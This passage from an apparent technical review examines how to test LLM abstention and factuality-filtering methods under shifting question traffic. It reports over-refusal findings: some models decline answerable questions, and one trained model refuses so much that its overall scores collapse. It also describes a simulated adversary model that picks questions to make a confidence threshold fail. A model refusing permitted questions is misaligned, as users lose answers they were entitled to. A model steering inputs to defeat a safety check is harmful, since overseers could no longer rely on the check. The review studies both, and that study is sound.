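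Memorisation can make the result misleading and is hard to rule out. TriviaQA dates from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019, so a 2026 model may have seen the questions and their answers in training. It would probably answer these consistently and correctly, making the dataset look easy and the model's confidence scores look reliable. If a model had memorised half of a dataset and got all of those questions right, an overall error rate of 7% would mean 14% on the rest. Switching from TriviaQA to Natural Questions could therefore partly mean switching from memorised questions to new ones, and the two error rates alone can't show whether this or a real difference in difficulty explains a change. Comparing them with the error rate on similar questions about events after the model's training ended would help, although newer facts may also be harder. Rewording old questions keeps the facts the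 same, but it reveals memorisation only if the model depends on the exact wording.

### Checks before crediting or blaming a method

- Find the lowest selective risk that any threshold can reach on each dataset, and don't judge a method on a target below it.
- Report the answer rate and the violation beside the selective risk.
- Have people regrade a sample from each dataset, with extra high-scoring answers, and don't grade with the model that supplies the score.
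- Run a full-feedback version on the same stream.
- Keep the model version, numerical precision, temperature and prompt fixed, then test changes to them separately.
- Choose settings before seeing the stream, and repeat the test with other lengths and points of change.
- Try reworded questions and questions newer than the model.

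## Do constructed shifts resemble real question traffic?

Users ask about many subjects at once, return to old ones, and bring up things that happened last week, whereas a spliced test stream might contain 3,000 questions from one dataset followed by 3,000 from another. A method's success on a spliced stream predicts its success in use only if these differences don't matter much, and there is little evidence yet on whether they do.

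### Real prompts in the order people sent them

Hu and colleagues built a dataset called WildChat+ to test CoFact, their method for filtering out doubtful claims, on real traffic. They started from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the prompts that Wikipedia could answer and GPT-4o to name the relevant articles. A language model then checked each claim in the responses against passages from those articles. Because labelling was expensive, they labelled the responses to a random sample of 1,450 prompts.

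Some of the labels are debatable. In one response, CoFact removed the claim that the code editor Visual Studio Code is open-source, and Hu and colleagues count this as catching a false claim. But Microsoft publishes the editor's source code under an open licence and distributes the finished program under a different one, so the claim is true of the source code but not of the finished program.

To see whether the mix of topics changed, they sorted the prompts into ten topics and plotted each topic's share over 40 time intervals. They describe the changes as rapid, though some of the movement is probably chance. If the plot uses only the 1,450 labelled prompts, each interval holds about 36. With so few prompts, if a topic always made up 20% of traffic, its measured share would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. They also cite a 2023 study by Reimer and colleagues of archived search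 queries, in which terms related to Covid-19 rose and fell sharply during the pandemic.

CoFact was compared with two methods that don't update during the stream. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use a single cut-off and warn that their guarantee may fail if the inputs change drastically. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the cut-off depend on features of the prompt and response. This protects against changes in the mix of inputs, but only the kinds that the user specifies in advance.

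All three methods were calibrated on the earlier half of WildChat+ and tested on the later half, with a target of 90% of responses free of false claims. The two methods compared with CoFact stayed below 90% for most of the test. CoFact was also below 90% over the first 50 steps, but it came close to the target after about 150 of the roughly 350 steps plotted.

If the later prompts had resembled the earlier ones, the single cut-off should have stayed near 90%, so its shortfall is evidence that real traffic changed enough to matter. CoFact came closer to 90%, but this is weaker evidence that it followed the changes as they happened, because a slightly stricter single cut-off would also have come closer. Hu and colleagues could have tested this with the fixed-weight version described earlier, but they report it only for simulated streams.

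Those simulated streams used two other datasets. The medical stream (MedLFQA) moved towards longer responses, and the stream of short biographies (WikiData) moved towards people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer views. The table gives the range of results across four patterns of change.

| Method | Medical: responses free of false claims | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: responses free of false claims | Biographies: claims kept |
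|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Cut-off that depends on features | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

The single cut-off missed the target by 7 to 9 points on one dataset and by about 2 on the other, so a simulated shift is a poor guide to how large the shortfall would be on real prompts. The pattern of change mattered much less than the dataset. CoFact's average hardly varied between a steady ramp, a square wave, a sine wave and random switching, although errors can cancel out in an average over 2,000 steps.

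### When the correct answer changes

New facts can break CoFact's assumption that a given response to a prompt keeps the same chance of error. "The current pope is Francis" was correct until he died in April 2025. Because the prompt and response are both familiar, nothing would cause CoFact to change the cut-off. The model's confidence wouldn't help either, because a model with no information about his death would be as confident as before.

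WildChat+ probably can't reveal this kind of failure. Hu and colleagues fetched the passages through Wikipedia's public interface, and they don't describe matching each passage to the date of the conversation. If all the labels rest on one later version of Wikipedia, an answer that was right at the time but has since gone out of date is labeled wrong from the start, so no answer changes from right to wrong within the dataset.

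CoFact's theory also requires a limit on how much more common any kind of prompt can become. Suppose a topic makes up 1% of 725 calibration prompts and later grows to 20% of the traffic. About seven labelled examples then receive a fifth of the total weight. If the topic is a new event nobody had asked about before, there are no examples to reweight.

### Topics that come back

Studies of much larger logs can show how topics change over time, but not whether the answers were right. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. On mobile phones, health was the most common topic in every month and at every hour. Other topics varied by time of day and time of year. Microsoft's summary of the paper reports more conversations about relationships in February and a surge of philosophical questions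 in the early morning.

Real question traffic looks more like a stable base with smaller recurring changes than a switch between two datasets. The periodic stream comes closest to this pattern, but each of its blocks contains questions from only one dataset, so it exaggerates the size of each change.

Whether a method can follow a daily cycle depends on how busy the service is. The Copilot sample averages about 137,000 conversations a day. At one question per conversation, a stream of 30,000 questions would cover about five hours, and a method that uses the last 1,000 questions could easily follow a change between night and morning. On a service with 100 questions a day, those 1,000 questions would span ten days, so the method would average over the daily cycle. Converting a test's recovery time from questions to hours or weeks therefore requires knowing the volume of traffic.

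### Simulated users and adversaries

Lee and colleagues tried to approximate real use by having language models play the user. In one simulation, GPT-5.4-mini asked questions about a passage drawn at random from 20,962 SQuAD passages, GPT-5.4 answered, and a second copy of GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers. The simulated user moved to a new passage when it had finished with the current one, or after ten turns at most. Across 15,000 questions with a target risk of 0.10, ExAUL's cumulative selective risk fell steadily to about 0.11, compared with about 0.19 without abstention. Since the cumulative risk was still falling, the risk on recent answers must have been lower than 0.11.

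This simulation lets a question depend on the previous answer and varies the length of each conversation, whereas a fixed schedule sets the order of questions in advance. But its passages change too often for the test to show much about adapting. With at most ten questions per passage, the stream covers at least 1,500 passages, and a memory of 1,000 questions would average over at least 100 passages. All the passages come at random from one pool, so the mix barely changes from one set of 1,000 questions to the next, and a single well-chosen threshold could do well. The simulation also leaves out new facts and users who don't rate answers.

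In a second simulation, GPT-5.4-mini chose questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA to try to make ExAUL fail. Its instructions said that the system was learning a threshold. It could see which earlier answers the system had shown or withheld and which were right, but not the algorithm or the confidence score. At first it asked only hard questions, and ExAUL abstained more. It then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Lee and colleagues report that ExAUL kept its risk under this test's 20% target over 15,000 questions.

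Unlike a fixed schedule, this adversary chooses questions based on the method's own decisions. It might therefore find a weakness that the tester hadn't thought of, such as a threshold that is slow to loosen. However, it is hard to know how much pressure this adversary applied. Lee and colleagues call it a realistic stand-in rather than the strongest possible opponent, and a run with randomly chosen questions would have shown how much damage its choices did. Methods are also hard to compare because each one receives a different stream of questions. If the tester replays a recorded stream to a second method, the questions no longer depend on that method's decisions.

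### Questions ordered by date

Another way to get a natural shift is to sort questions by when the events in them happened. A model should be able to answer questions about events before its training cutoff, the date its training data end, but not about later ones.

Studies disagree on how abruptly performance changes over time. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) generated questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024, and found that accuracy fell over the whole period, more steeply around the models' cutoffs. Giving the models recent news articles raised accuracy, but it still declined over time. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looked for distinct points at which performance changes. Most models had one or two, Mixtral-8x22B had three, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had none because it did badly throughout. Real loss of knowledge can therefore appear as a gradual decline or as one or more sudden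 drops, depending on the model and how the tester measures it.

Models also differ in how often they decline questions about events they can't know. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates after the change ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5-Flash, so a threshold would have many answers left to filter for Gemma but few for Gemini. A high refusal rate doesn't guarantee low selective risk. One Mistral model refused nearly all the questions about 2025 but got all 15 that it attempted wrong, so its selective risk for that year was 100%.

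Models can also refuse questions they could have answered. *TiEBe* (2025) found that accuracy fell and most models refused more on events from 2023 to 2025, but that the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 also refused unusually often on events before its cutoff. *ERA* (2026) used events from Wikipedia's pages for the years 2010 to 2025 to test a model trained to abstain when retrieved documents don't contain enough evidence. The model declined many of the questions it should have, but it also declined so many others that its answers scored very poorly overall.

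There is less evidence on confidence scores than on accuracy and refusals, and it is mixed. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) split 500 questions at each model's cutoff. When models predicted dates without web search, DeepSeek R1's calibration error fell from 0.497 before the cutoff to 0.278 after it. A Claude Sonnet model's error also fell, from 0.311 to 0.251, while a third model's rose slightly, from 0.321 to 0.339. The questions on either side of a cutoff differ in other ways too, so the split doesn't isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

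*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) avoids memorised answers by using only prediction-market questions that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest cutoff of any model tested. This is a clean test of confidence about the future, but because all 300 questions closed after the cutoff, the test includes no shift to measure.

Sorting questions by event date also doesn't match the order in which people ask them. Someone using a chatbot today may ask about last week and then about ancient Rome. Even if a model's knowledge stops abruptly, the share of questions beyond its cutoff is likely to rise gradually as the model ages. Suppose a system gets 8% of its answers wrong on older events and 60% on newer ones, and the newer ones grow from none to 10% of its answers over six months. Selective risk then climbs from 8% to 13.2%. When the developer installs a newer model, the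 risk may drop back at once, but the confidence scores may change too. None of the three standard schedules reproduces this repeated pattern of gradual rise and sudden drop.

### Choosing between constructed streams and recorded traffic

The main advantage of a constructed stream is that the tester knows when the questions change and can therefore measure recovery. The tester can also separate causes that occur together in real use by running the stream again with new draws, reversing it, shuffling it, or changing only the feedback. Recorded traffic happened only once, and labelling it takes a lot of work because someone has to grade the withheld answers as well as the ones users saw. WildChat+ has 1,450 labelled prompts, while Lee and colleagues could draw on 172,000 questions with reference answers.

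Recorded traffic has the mixtures and recurring topics that spliced datasets lack, and it may reveal changes that a tester wouldn't think to include. It also shows how rarely users provide feedback. If users rated 2% of answers, a system that showed 15,000 answers would receive only 300 ratings. Those ratings might also be wrong, because users often don't know the answers to the questions they ask. Late feedback causes further errors, because the system keeps using its old threshold until the feedback arrives.

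Conclusions about how a method works should carry over best to real traffic. A method that weights all past losses equally will be slow to reverse a long-held preference whatever the questions are about, and a method that gets fewer ratings will learn more slowly. ExAUL's guarantee holds for any order of questions, including a natural one, but only if every answer it shows gets a rating. The measured risks and recovery times are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the datasets, the feedback and the speed of change. A ranking of methods may not carry over either if it depends on a block length that real traffic doesn't have.

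A tester can combine the two approaches by taking the schedule from a log. The schedule q(t) would be the recorded share of a topic over time instead of a step or a ramp, and the questions would come from datasets with known answers. The tester could then delete most of the ratings and delay the rest to match what the service receives. This stream would be repeatable and have a realistic shape, but it would still need some questions whose correct answers change partway through, such as who holds a particular office.
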